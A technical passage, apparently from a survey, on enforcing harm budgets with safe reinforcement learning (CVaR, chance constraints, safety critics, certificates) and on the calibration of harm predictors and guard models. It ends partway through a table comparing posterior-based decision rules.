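Most data in a replay buffer comes from earlier versions of the policy, which may have taken different risks. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) corrects for this by weighting each stored action by the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing it to the old policy's. Kim and Oh apply these weights to the cost and its square to get a mean and a variance, which they use in the same Gaussian formula for CVaR.

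They proved that the resulting error is small when the new policy is close both to the current policy and to the one that collected the data. Including that error in the constraint would force very small updates, so their algorithm leaves it out and instead uses a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work but doesn't guarantee that the trained policy satisfies the constraint.

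In the experiments, a variant without the correction, which treated old data as if the current policy had produced it, violated the constraint more often. Using more data per update also reduced violations. In one task, raising the batch from 2,000 to 10,000 steps cut total violations during training from about 85,000 to 28,000, although reward fell too.

Kim and Oh trained a wheeled robot in simulation and then ran it for ten episodes in a real room with obstacles. It never came within 0.2 metres of an obstacle, which was how they defined failure. Ten episodes without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%. They left two other CVaR methods, including Yang and colleagues' Gaussian version, out of the real-world test because the agents trained with those methods had learned to stay at their starting positions. Cost results mean little without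 reward results, since a robot that doesn't move can satisfy a cost limit.

### Overestimating the probability of failure

The same bootstrapping works for a chance constraint, where the critic predicts the probability of failure and needs no model of the tail. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* biases that prediction upwards because a critic that underestimates the probability could let the robot crash while exploring.

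The method adds two terms to the critic's usual training loss. One raises the predicted failure probability of actions that the current policy would choose, and the other lowers it for actions in the replay buffer. As a result, actions that the policy favours but has seldom tried get a higher predicted failure probability than they would under the usual loss alone.

To act, the robot samples an action from its policy and checks whether the predicted failure probability is below a threshold. If not, it samples again, up to 100 times. If every action fails the check, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted failure probability. The threshold is (1 − γ) times the difference between the harm budget and the failure rate in the last round of training. With γ at 0.99, a budget of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate exceeds the budget,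 the threshold is negative and no action can pass.

The second safeguard limits how much the policy can change in one update, because the critic's predictions describe behaviour close to its training data. The paper proves an upper bound on the new policy's failure probability. The bound equals the harm budget plus a sampling error and a term for the policy change, minus a term for the critic's overestimation. With the settings used in the experiments, the policy-change term is about 1,400 times the largest average change in predicted failure that the new policy causes in any state. Without the overestimation term, that change would have to be below 0.0007 for the bound to fall under 100%. The bound shows which errors matter, but it doesn't guarantee a 3% failure rate.

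The experiments covered five simulated tasks, such as walking without falling and pushing a block without toppling it. The method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Two of the baselines also eventually reached almost no failures, so the main gain was that failures fell sooner. Even with the budget set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first, and failure rates dropped below the budgets only after about 500 episodes. The critic starts out inaccurate and needs some failures to learn from.

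### A distribution-free bound from the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess keep the mean and variance but drop the Gaussian assumption. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(C ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²), for any x > 0.

The probability of exceeding a limit t stays within a harm budget δ if μ ≤ t and (1/δ − 1)σ² ≤ (t − μ)². For a budget of 2%, this means μ + 7σ ≤ t. A planner who assumed a Gaussian distribution would require only μ + 2.05σ ≤ t.

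The algorithm also has to learn the variance, which requires the average squared total cost of an episode. Canary splits this square into the amounts added at each step. If y is the cost so far and the next step adds cost c, the squared total grows by c² + 2yc. An ordinary critic can predict the sum of these amounts, provided y is part of the state.

The main statistical advantage of using the mean and variance is that every episode with any cost contributes to them. With a 2% budget and 1,000 episodes, only about 20 episodes fall in the tail that determines the CVaR, so an estimate from those episodes is noisy. Tangri and Calliess show that, relative to its size, the variance of the CVaR estimate grows in proportion to 1/δ as the budget δ shrinks, while that of their estimate depends on how often episodes have any cost. This helps when small costs are frequent, as with battery use, but not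 when an agent causes no harm in 99.9% of its runs and a disaster in the rest.

Canary was compared with two CVaR methods: CVaR-CPO, which uses a distributional critic and a trust region, and CPPO, which uses a Lagrange multiplier. The three simulated tasks were a four-legged walker with a battery budget, a robot avoiding hazards, and a small grid with icy squares. Each method was trained 30 times per task with a 2% budget. The violation rates and rewards below are averages over the second half of training.

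| Task | Method | Episodes over the cost limit | Training runs within the 2% budget | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| Walker | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Walker | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| Hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| Hazards | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Hazards | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| Icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| Icy grid | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
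| Icy grid | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |

The policies trained with CVaR-CPO exceeded the 2% budget in every training run on the walker task, so they can't have met the stricter CVaR limit either. The stricter limit gave no protection once training had to estimate the CVaR and optimise against it.

Canary did better, even though every training run on the walker and hazard tasks ended with its Cantelli constraint violated. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on the walker task and 5.0 on the hazard task, when the constraint required 7. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that violation rates stay below 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were lower because the inequality allows for far worse distributions than these. The looseness of the bound kept Canary safe on those tasks, but it also reduced its reward. CVaR-CPO earned 60% more reward on the hazard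 task with the same share of compliant runs.

For the same distances, a Gaussian tail would predict violation rates of about one in a billion for the walker and one in ten million for the hazard task. The observed rates were about two million times higher for the walker and 30,000 times higher for the hazard task.

### Rare costs and the critic's own predictions

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* addresses a weakness in how these algorithms set the multiplier. If the critic underestimates the tail, a multiplier that depends on the critic stays too low, and the policy has little reason to become safer. The paper keeps a quantile critic for choosing actions but sets the multiplier from the CVaR of the costs in recent episodes. (The "Langevin" part adds noise to the training of the reward critics. Adding it to the cost critic made the CVaR estimates worse.)

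Observed costs are a better check than the critic's own estimates, but a window of 100 recent episodes contains only five from the worst 5%. The policy also still uses the critic to compare individual actions. The paper proves that the error in the critic's CVaR is at most e/√α, where α is the tail fraction and e is the root-mean-square error across all the critic's quantiles. This bound is about 4.5e for the worst 5% and 10e for the worst 1%. Computing e requires knowing the true distribution, so the result shows how the error can grow further into the tail, but not how large it is.

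Bootstrapping also spreads errors backwards, because an underestimate of the tail in one state becomes part of the target for the states before it. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, build targets with TD(λ), which mixes in observed costs from several steps and so depends less on the critic's prediction for the next state. The policy also shifts towards actions with low estimated costs, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that training consequently favours critics that underestimate cost. Some critics add a margin for model uncertainty, which can help where data are scarce.

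None of these changes can teach the critic about a harm that the agent has never encountered. Yang and colleagues trained their 2021 agents for 3 million steps, or 3,000 episodes of the maximum length. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes has a 74% chance of never appearing during that training. If it would cause 100,000 units of harm, it truly contributes 10 to the mean and 200 to the 5% CVaR. If it never appeared, the critic would learn that both contributions are zero, and further bootstrapping would reinforce those estimates.

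The usual tests wouldn't reveal the mistake either. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports results on ten tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. The method's mean cost was within the limit on all ten tasks and the lowest of the six methods on seven. A quantile version of Yang and colleagues' algorithm met the limit on nine. These are good results for average cost, but the comparison doesn't include CVaR, which the method was designed to control. The evaluation used 30 episodes, so the worst 5% would be one and a half episodes. On a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1 per episode, which allows almost no collisions, every method's cost stayed above the limit.

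Passing such a benchmark is reasonable evidence that one algorithm is safer than another on those tasks, but it doesn't bound the probability of a rare disaster, even inside the simulator.

### Bellman distributional certificates

Lu and Yi obtain such a bound by not using a neural network. Their method applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and it certifies that the total discounted cost exceeds a limit with probability at most the harm budget.

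The method tracks how much of the cost limit remains. Let q(s, b) be the probability that an agent in state s with b units left will eventually run out. If the policy takes action a, then

q(s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − c(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Working backwards from a distant final step, where q is 1 if the agent has overspent and 0 otherwise, gives the violation probability at the start. (The full version also keeps track of time, because of the discount.) The method rounds costs up and the initial allowance down, so rounding can only make the answer more cautious.

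This is also bootstrapping, but with a known error at each step. The transition probabilities P are unknown, so each backward step uses the most dangerous probabilities compatible with the samples. With high probability, the resulting bound holds for every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, so the learner doesn't need fresh samples for each candidate.

The number of samples required is roughly

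|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable loss of return, and ρ is a safety margin: the method competes with the best policy whose violation probability is at most δ − ρ. Lu and Yi also prove that no method with this kind of access can do much better in the worst case. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, a discount of 0.99 and a margin of half a percentage point, the second term alone is 40 billion.

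The theorem requires the ability to sample any action in any state, which is as demanding as the number of samples it requires. Such sampling is possible in a simulator but seldom with a real robot or a company's file system. The theorem also assumes a known cap on how many next states each action can lead to, and a solver that can find a near-optimal certified policy, with no limit on its running time.

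A second algorithm in the paper needs only ordinary episodes. It trains a policy by trial and error, estimates the policy's violation probability on episodes not used in training, and accepts the policy only if the estimate plus a margin is within budget. For a 1% budget, a margin of half a percentage point and a 5% certificate failure probability, the formula gives about 295,000 fresh episodes. A test designed for rare events can need far fewer, since 299 episodes without a violation are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. But a policy with a true rate of 0.5%, well within budget, would pass that test only 22% of the time.

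Lu and Yi tried the first algorithm on a simulated power grid with 14 connection points. The agent charged and discharged a battery, the cost was overloaded power lines, and the harm budget was 15%. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the algorithm produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy in all 60. A comparison method that limited expected cost tightly enough to guarantee the same 15% budget produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its return would have been 0.2% lower.

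## Miscalibrated harm estimates

Most harm predictors come without a certificate like Lu and Yi's. The operator has a score and has to decide how far to trust it. The usual standard is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if, among actions with the same score, the share that turn out to be harmful equals that score:

P(C = 1 | p̂) = p̂.

Here C is 1 if the action causes harm and 0 otherwise, and p̂ is the predicted risk. If the predictor is calibrated, 2% of the actions with a predicted risk of 2% cause harm.

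Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful. If 0.5% of an agent's actions are harmful, a guard that scores every action at 0.5% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful actions from safe ones. Calibration is still enough to keep the overall harm rate within the budget.

### What a calibrated score guarantees

Suppose the guard accepts an action only if its score is at most δ. Sort the accepted actions into groups with the same score. Calibration means that in the group with score p̂, a share p̂ is harmful, and p̂ is at most δ. The harm rate among all accepted actions is the average of these shares, weighted by the size of each group, so

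P(C = 1 | accepted) = E[p̂ | accepted] ≤ δ.

The proof assumes that the actions come from the distribution on which the guard is calibrated and that acceptance depends only on the score. It bounds only the average risk of the accepted actions, so individual actions can exceed the budget. For example, a score of 1% is calibrated if half the actions with that score carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk.

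Trained predictors are never exactly calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a score and the frequency of harm at that score:

ECE = E| P(C = 1 | p̂) − p̂ |.

Let e be the same average with every rejected action counted as zero, so that e is at most the ECE. Then

P(C = 1 | accepted) ≤ E[p̂ | accepted] + e / P(accepted).

The division is there because e is an average over all actions, while the error it measures falls entirely on the accepted ones.

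In the running example, the guard accepts 9,000 of 10,000 daily actions with a mean score of 0.5%, so it predicts 45 harmful outcomes. If e is 1.8%, the second term of the bound is 1.8% / 0.9, or 2%. The harm rate could then be as high as 2.5%, which is 225 harmful actions a day. To guarantee that the harm rate stays within the 1% budget with these scores, e would have to be at most 0.45%. The bound describes the worst case, in which every error is an underestimate.

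The second term can be very large for a guard that accepts few actions. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, give an example that also applies to harm budgets. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, and the guard scores the harmful ones at 0.999% and the harmless ones at 1.001%. Every score is within 0.001 percentage points of 1%, and scoring every action at exactly 1% would be perfectly calibrated. Yet with a 1% threshold, the guard accepts all the harmful actions and no others. Here e is about 0.99% and the guard accepts 1% of actions, so the bound on the harm rate among accepted actions is 100%, which is also the true rate.

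### Measuring calibration error

The ECE is hard to measure. When scores vary continuously, almost no two actions have the same score, so nobody can observe how often harm occurs at a score of exactly 0.73%. Researchers therefore sort N labelled cases into bins of similar scores and compute

Σ (n_m / N) · | harm rate in bin m − mean score in bin m |,

where n_m is the number of cases in bin m. Rossellini and colleagues point to earlier work showing that such estimates are unstable and biased, and that no method can give a useful upper confidence bound on the true ECE in general.

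Binning can also hide the errors that matter for a small harm budget. With ten equal-width bins, all scores below 10% share a bin. Suppose half the actions in that bin have a score of 0.5% and a true risk of 3%, and the other half have a score of 8% and a true risk of 5.5%. Both the mean score and the harm rate are 4.25%, so the bin's measured error is zero. A guard with a 1% budget accepts the first half, and 3% of those actions are harmful.

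Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure that suits thresholds better, the cutoff calibration error. Each range of scores has an error equal to the absolute difference between its harm rate and its mean score, multiplied by the share of actions in the range. The cutoff error is the largest of these errors over all ranges. It can replace e in the bound above because the accepted actions are those with scores from 0 to δ. It is never larger than the ECE, and researchers can estimate it reliably from data.

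According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), a small cutoff error protects decisions that become steadily more cautious as the score rises, including any single threshold. If the guarantee had to cover every possible decision rule, halving the uncertainty would take at least eight times as much data instead of four times as much. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another measure, rankECE, that is also estimable and useful for decisions.

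An operator with one fixed threshold can more simply label a random sample of accepted actions and compare the number of harmful ones with the sum of the sample's scores. In the running example, the scores of 1,000 accepted actions would sum to 5, while a true harm rate of 2.5% would produce about 25 harmful outcomes. The operator can also use such labels to set the threshold directly, without trusting the score.

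### How prediction errors affect CVaR

For graded harm, let C be the true cost and Ĉ the predicted cost. If the predictor is never wrong by more than e, then C is at most Ĉ + e in every case. CVaR cannot fall when costs rise, and it increases by exactly e when every cost increases by e. Therefore

CVaR_α(C) ≤ CVaR_α(Ĉ) + e,

and the operator can allow for the error by lowering the limit by e.

Tests usually measure an average error, E|C − Ĉ|, because nobody can check every case. An average error of e can change CVaR by as much as e/α. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove this using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two cost distributions are and is never larger than the average error. The bound follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, s + E[max(C − s, 0)]/α. For any threshold s, an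 average error of e changes the expected excess over s by at most e, which the formula divides by α.

An average error of 0.01 can therefore become an error of 0.2 at a 5% tail and 1.0 at a 1% tail. Both figures are attainable. Suppose 1% of actions cause one unit of harm, the rest cause none, and the predictor returns zero for all of them. Its average error is only 0.01. Its predicted CVaR is zero at any tail share, while the true CVaR is 0.2 for the worst 5% and 1.0 for the worst 1%. (The e/√α bound in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* looks milder, but it uses the root-mean-square error, which is 0.1 here. It gives 0.45 and 1.0.)

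### How prediction errors affect a chance constraint

Chance constraints have a different weakness. They count any cost above the limit t as a violation, however small the excess. If the predicted cost is always exactly t and the true cost is always slightly higher, the average error is tiny, but the true probability of exceeding t is 100% even though the predictor puts it at zero. A bound on average error alone cannot rule this out, so the operator needs a safety margin η below the limit.

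If the true cost exceeds t, then either the predicted cost was above t − η or the prediction was too low by more than η. Markov's inequality limits how often large errors can occur: with an average error of e, an error greater than η has a probability of at most e/η. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(C > t) ≤ P(Ĉ > t − η) + e/η.

Suppose the limit is 20, the average error is 0.05 and the budget is 1%. With a margin of 10, errors can add at most 0.5%, so the operator must keep the probability that predicted harm exceeds 10 at or below 0.5%. With a margin of 5, errors can add up to 1%, which is the whole budget.

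If the error is at most e in every case, a margin of e is enough, and the extra term disappears.

Neither constraint is more robust to every kind of error. If a predictor estimates the harm of a 1,000-unit disaster at 100 units, a chance constraint with a limit of 20 is unaffected because both values exceed the limit, but the predicted CVaR could be ten times too low. An error of half a unit near the limit can change whether the chance constraint is satisfied, while changing CVaR by at most half a unit. For binary harm, the two constraints are equivalent.

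### An overconfident Gaussian margin

Errors in a predictor's stated uncertainty are especially damaging when the budget is small. Suppose costs follow a normal distribution with a mean μ that the planner knows, and the planner chooses decisions so that μ plus 1.645 estimated standard deviations, the multiple for a 5% budget, equals the limit t. If the estimated standard deviation is half the true one, the limit is only 0.82 true standard deviations above the mean, and the cost exceeds it about 20% of the time.

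| Intended violation rate | Actual violation rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4 times |
| 1% | 12% | 12 times |
| 0.1% | 6% | 61 times |
| One in a million | 0.9% | 8,700 times |

The same halving makes the actual risk exceed a strict budget by a much larger factor than a loose one, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off steeply. The last row uses the per-action limit from the running example, which corresponds to a 1% chance of any harm in a day.

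The relative error is smaller for CVaR than for the violation probability. When the predicted standard deviation is half the true one, the planner underestimates the 5% CVaR by 1.03 true standard deviations and the 0.1% CVaR by 1.68. These errors are still enough to make the planner exceed a limit, but they do not grow by a factor of thousands.

An error this large would be easy to find with labelled outcomes. If the intended violation rate is 0.1% and the actual rate is 6%, the chance of seeing no violation in 100 independent trials is about 0.2%. The danger is greatest when nobody observes the outcomes, or when the predicted spread is accurate in ordinary conditions but too small in unusual ones.

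### Measured calibration of guard models

Guard models are language models that classify a user's request or another model's reply as safe or unsafe. Developers get a probability from a guard model by comparing the weight it gives to the two verdicts. Most calibration studies compare the model's confidence in its chosen verdict with how often that verdict is correct. This is close to comparing predicted and actual harm, but it puts safe and unsafe verdicts in the same bins, where opposite errors can cancel.

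*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, tested nine guards. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% for replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. An accurate guard could still be poorly calibrated. On requests disguised to get past safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of harmful requests a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right.

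*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to respond consistently to rewordings of the same text reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by 35–40% on a benchmark of harmful replies, though the error stayed above 20%.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured 13 guards on seven benchmarks that they had not used to train their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard reaches its verdict indirectly, by hiding parts of the text and comparing how well it can reconstruct them if it assumes the text is safe and if it assumes the text is unsafe. The table shows seven of the guards. The last column is the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

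| Guard | Average ECE | Range across benchmarks | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9–16.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5–26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1–23.8% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 3.5–30.5% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4–27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2–26.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 3.3–65.4% | 0.63 |

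The ranges matter more than the averages, because the same guard can have an ECE of 2.5% on one benchmark and 26.6% on another. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high. Llama Guard 4 evidently makes some mistakes with extreme confidence, and such mistakes let harmful actions past even a strict threshold.

None of these figures is low enough to show that the harm rate stays within a 1% budget. With 90% of actions accepted, even an ECE of 8.8% adds nearly 10 percentage points to the bound on the harm rate. The true rate may be far lower, because the ECE also includes overestimates and errors on rejected actions, but the benchmark result is not enough to show that.

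General-purpose models are often worse calibrated than dedicated guards. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave six general-purpose language models and four guards the same items from seven safety benchmarks. The general-purpose models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 12.6% and 36.8%. On the benchmarks that allow a fair comparison between the two groups, the guards had an average ECE of 13% and the general-purpose models 20.5%.

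Hu also calculates the error separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. This gap isn't really a measure of calibration, because even a calibrated predictor can have a large error on one group. For example, a calibrated predictor that gives every item a 30% chance of being harmful would favour "safe" with 70% confidence and be wrong on every harmful item, for an error of 70% on that group. The 73% error arose mostly because Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless items.

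OLMo 2 7B had the opposite problem. It missed 54% of harmful items, even though its overall ECE of 12.7% was nearly the lowest of the six. It might still meet a harm budget. If only 1% of an agent's actions were harmful and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of the actions it accepted would be harmful, compared with 1% if it accepted everything. Meeting the budget is therefore poor evidence that the guard works when harm is already about as rare as the budget allows.

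Safety critics in reinforcement learning make similar errors. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) compares its critic's classifications with the highest cost that occurred in the rest of the episode, and finds that the critic classifies a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. It also reports precision, the share of accepted steps that were safe. One minus precision is the harm rate that a budget limits.

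The best calibration results come from training on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a partly written reply will end up unsafe. Huang and colleagues had the language model finish each opening 16 times and used the share of unsafe endings as the training target. ProbGuard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 71.9% lower than the best existing method's. On one benchmark, it was 2.5% compared with 9.8%.

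Even 2.5% exceeds a 1% budget. Another trained model judges the endings to produce ProbGuard's targets, so the result shows agreement with that model and not necessarily with people. Sixteen samples also give a poor estimate of rare harm, because an opening with a true risk of 1% has an 85% chance of producing no unsafe endings among them. Training can average out this noise across many similar openings, but not for an unusual one.

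### Temperature scaling and other corrections

The simplest way to correct an overconfident predictor is temperature scaling. It converts the score into log-odds, z = log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)), divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts the result back:

p̂_new = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. Developers choose T by minimising log loss on labelled cases held out from training.

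Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of Hu's six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with the best temperatures ranging from 2.7 to 9.0. It keeps the order of the scores and never moves a score across 50%, so none of the models' verdicts changed.

Temperature scaling does change decisions under a harm budget, because their threshold is far from 50%. With a temperature of 2.7, a raw score of 0.1% becomes 7.2%. For a corrected score of 1%, an action would need a raw score of about four in a million at that temperature, and about one in 10¹⁸ at a temperature of 9.0. An operator would be relying on a single number, fitted mostly to less extreme cases, to interpret differences between extremely small scores. In addition, half of Hu's test items were harmful, and a correction fitted to that mix may not hold for traffic in which harm is rare.

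Temperature scaling helps much less when the labels come from a different benchmark. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on one benchmark and applied it to the others. The average ECE fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, and for one guard it rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels because it measures a guard's bias on an empty input and then corrects for it. This improved most guards' results on requests but made several guards' results on replies much worse.

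With more labels, a developer can fit a more flexible correction. Platt scaling adds an offset to temperature scaling, while isotonic regression can fit any curve that never decreases. Rossellini and colleagues prove a bound on the cutoff error of isotonic regression for a finite number of labels. They also construct a case where Platt scaling's error persists however much data the developer collects, because the true relationship doesn't have the shape the method assumes. That favours isotonic regression for harm budgets, provided the labelled cases include enough low-scoring actions that turned out to be harmful.

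### Rare harms and subgroups

A correction that depends only on the score cannot separate actions with the same score. Suppose a guard gives each of 10,000 actions a risk score of 0.5%. Of these, 9,900 are routine and have a true risk of 0.1%, while 100 share files with outsiders and have a true risk of 40%. The 100 file-sharing actions account for about 40 of the 50 expected harms, but the average true risk across all 10,000 actions is 0.499%. The guard is therefore almost perfectly calibrated at this score, and neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression would change anything.

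Errors in rare situations also have little effect on the ECE, even when those situations get a distinct score. If 0.5% of actions get a score of 1% but have a true risk of 60%, they add only about 0.3 percentage points to the ECE.

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) found that a classifier of toxic online comments had an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.3%, but an ECE of 3.9% to 14.4% on comments that mentioned particular identity groups. About 91% of the test comments mentioned no such group, so those comments dominated the overall ECE. The best temperature for temperature scaling was 1.0, which leaves every score unchanged.

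The 14.4% comes from 83 comments, and binned ECE tends to be too high in small samples, so part of the gap is probably noise. But the classifier was also wrong about four times as often on comments mentioning white people as on comments with no identity mention. Setting aside the 30% of comments it was least confident about reduced the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%, but a gap of 11 percentage points remained for that group. Passing uncertain cases to a person does not catch the classifier's confident mistakes.

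Changing the training did not solve the problem either. Giving rare groups more weight increased the largest gap in ECE to 23 percentage points. A method that focuses on the worst-performing group closed the gaps, but only by raising the ECE to about 12% on comments that mention no identity.

A more direct remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to predictors of hallucinations, safety violations and similar failures. If the list includes medical questions, for example, the scores must be right on average for those questions as well as overall. The bound on accepted actions then holds within each group, using that group's calibration error and acceptance rate.

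Multicalibration is practical at a large scale. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses in hundreds of production models and that does not need the developer to specify the protected groups. But any such method needs labelled examples from a group before it can correct the scores for that group, so it has almost nothing to fit for a kind of action that has caused harm only twice.

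In the extreme case, the predictor's training data contains no examples of the harm. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions. The safe action has no reward and no cost, while the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Having seen no harm, the cost model predicts zero cost for both, so the agent chooses the unsafe action. The algorithm raises the Lagrange multiplier after each violation, but the agent multiplies it by a predicted cost of zero and still prefers the unsafe action. Observed costs, which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses to set its multiplier, can therefore reveal that the agent is violating the constraint without showing it which action to avoid.

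### A planner with imperfect constraint signals

An experiment from October 2026 separates errors in the harm estimate from errors elsewhere in the system. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that generates many candidate action sequences, filters them through a list of constraints in order of importance, and uses the best remaining candidates to generate the next batch. For each constraint, the planner estimates a margin, which is positive if the plan is safe. In the experiment, a simulated robot had to get around a circular obstacle to a goal without leaving its workspace. Each condition had five runs.

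With exact margins, the robot reached the goal safely. It did equally well with margins from a small neural network trained on the whole workspace. When the network had seen only the area to the left of the obstacle, the robot stayed safe but stopped 3.3 units short of the goal. With random noise added to exact margins, it also stayed safe but stopped 3.9 units short. Among these constrained planners, the only violations occurred with exact margins and an 80% speed error in the planner's model of the robot's motion, when the robot reached the goal but violated constraints in three of the five runs.

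Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that errors in the margins make the planner too cautious, while errors in the model of motion make it falsely confident. The second claim is convincing, because an accurate harm estimate doesn't help if it is for a place where the robot will not be. The first probably depends on the set-up. The network predicted danger in the area it was not trained on, but another network could as easily have predicted safety there. Noise may have made the planner cautious because a plan must look safe at every step, so one bad reading is enough to reject it.

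The results were less reassuring in their larger experiment, in which a simulated robot pushed a block. The experiment combined a learned model of motion with a network that predicted the probability of a violation. When avoiding the obstacle was the more important of the two safety constraints, the share of steps in violation rose from 0.5% with exact information to 10.4% with learned predictions. When staying in a lane was more important, lane violations fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. The planner also treated any predicted violation probability below 50% as safe, so even with perfectly calibrated predictions it would have accepted risks far above a 1% budget.

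## Uncertainty about the harm probability itself

An operator can't tell from a calibrated probability alone how well the harm rate is known. A predicted risk of 0.59% can come from long experience with actions that cause harm at that rate, or from not knowing which of two very different rates is correct. Researchers call randomness in the outcomes aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance of the right model epistemic uncertainty. Repeated rolls of a die can reduce epistemic uncertainty by showing whether it is loaded, but they don't make the next roll of a fair die more predictable.

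Suppose an agent starts sending files through an unfamiliar web service, and two theories fit the evidence so far. Under the low-risk theory, 0.1% of transfers cause harm, and under the high-risk theory, 5% do. The posterior, which is the probability of each theory given the data, is 90% for low risk and 10% for high risk. The posterior mean probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, which is within a 1% budget. Yet over 10,000 transfers, the agent will cause about 10 harms if the low-risk theory is true or about 500 if the high-risk theory is true, and almost certainly not a number close to the 59 implied by the mean.

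### Shared and independent errors

Averaging works well when errors are independent. Suppose the agent instead uses 10,000 unrelated services once each, and each service has its own 10% chance of being high-risk. The high-risk services cause about 50 harms and the others about 9, for a total of about 59 with a standard deviation of about 8. A 1% rate allows 100 harms, and the chance of exceeding that is less than one in a million.

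With a single service, all 10,000 predictions are wrong in the same direction. The expected total is still 59, but the standard deviation is 147 and the chance of more than 100 harms is 10%. An operator who wants to minimise total harm across many unrelated projects can still use the average, but one who has promised that this agent will stay below a 1% harm rate cannot, because there is a 10% chance that the rate will be five times that limit.

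Switching to CVaR doesn't help if the constraint applies to one action at a time, because the CVaR of a binary harm depends only on the same average probability. It does help if the constraint applies to the total number of harms over all 10,000 transfers. The 5% CVaR of that total is about 75 harms when errors are independent and about 517 when they are shared.

One advantage of shared uncertainty is that evidence from a few actions applies to all of them. If the first 100 transfers cause no harm, the posterior probability of the high-risk theory falls from 10% to 0.07%. If the first transfer causes harm, it rises to 85%. The operator can therefore begin with a small trial of 100 transfers, which would cause about five harms if the high-risk theory is true. This works only if harms are detected quickly.

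### Limiting the mean, an upper bound or the worst plausible theory

There are three common ways to apply a harm budget to a posterior:

- Limit the posterior mean.
- Limit an upper confidence bound, such as the rate that the true harm rate has at most a 5% chance of exceeding.
- Limit the harm rate under the worst plausible theory, where a theory counts as plausible if its posterior is above some cutoff.

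The table applies these rules to four posteriors, with a budget of 1% and a plausibility cutoff of 2%.

| Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Worst plausible theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on a harm rate of 0.1%, 10% on 5% | 0.59%, accept | 5%, reject | 5%, reject |
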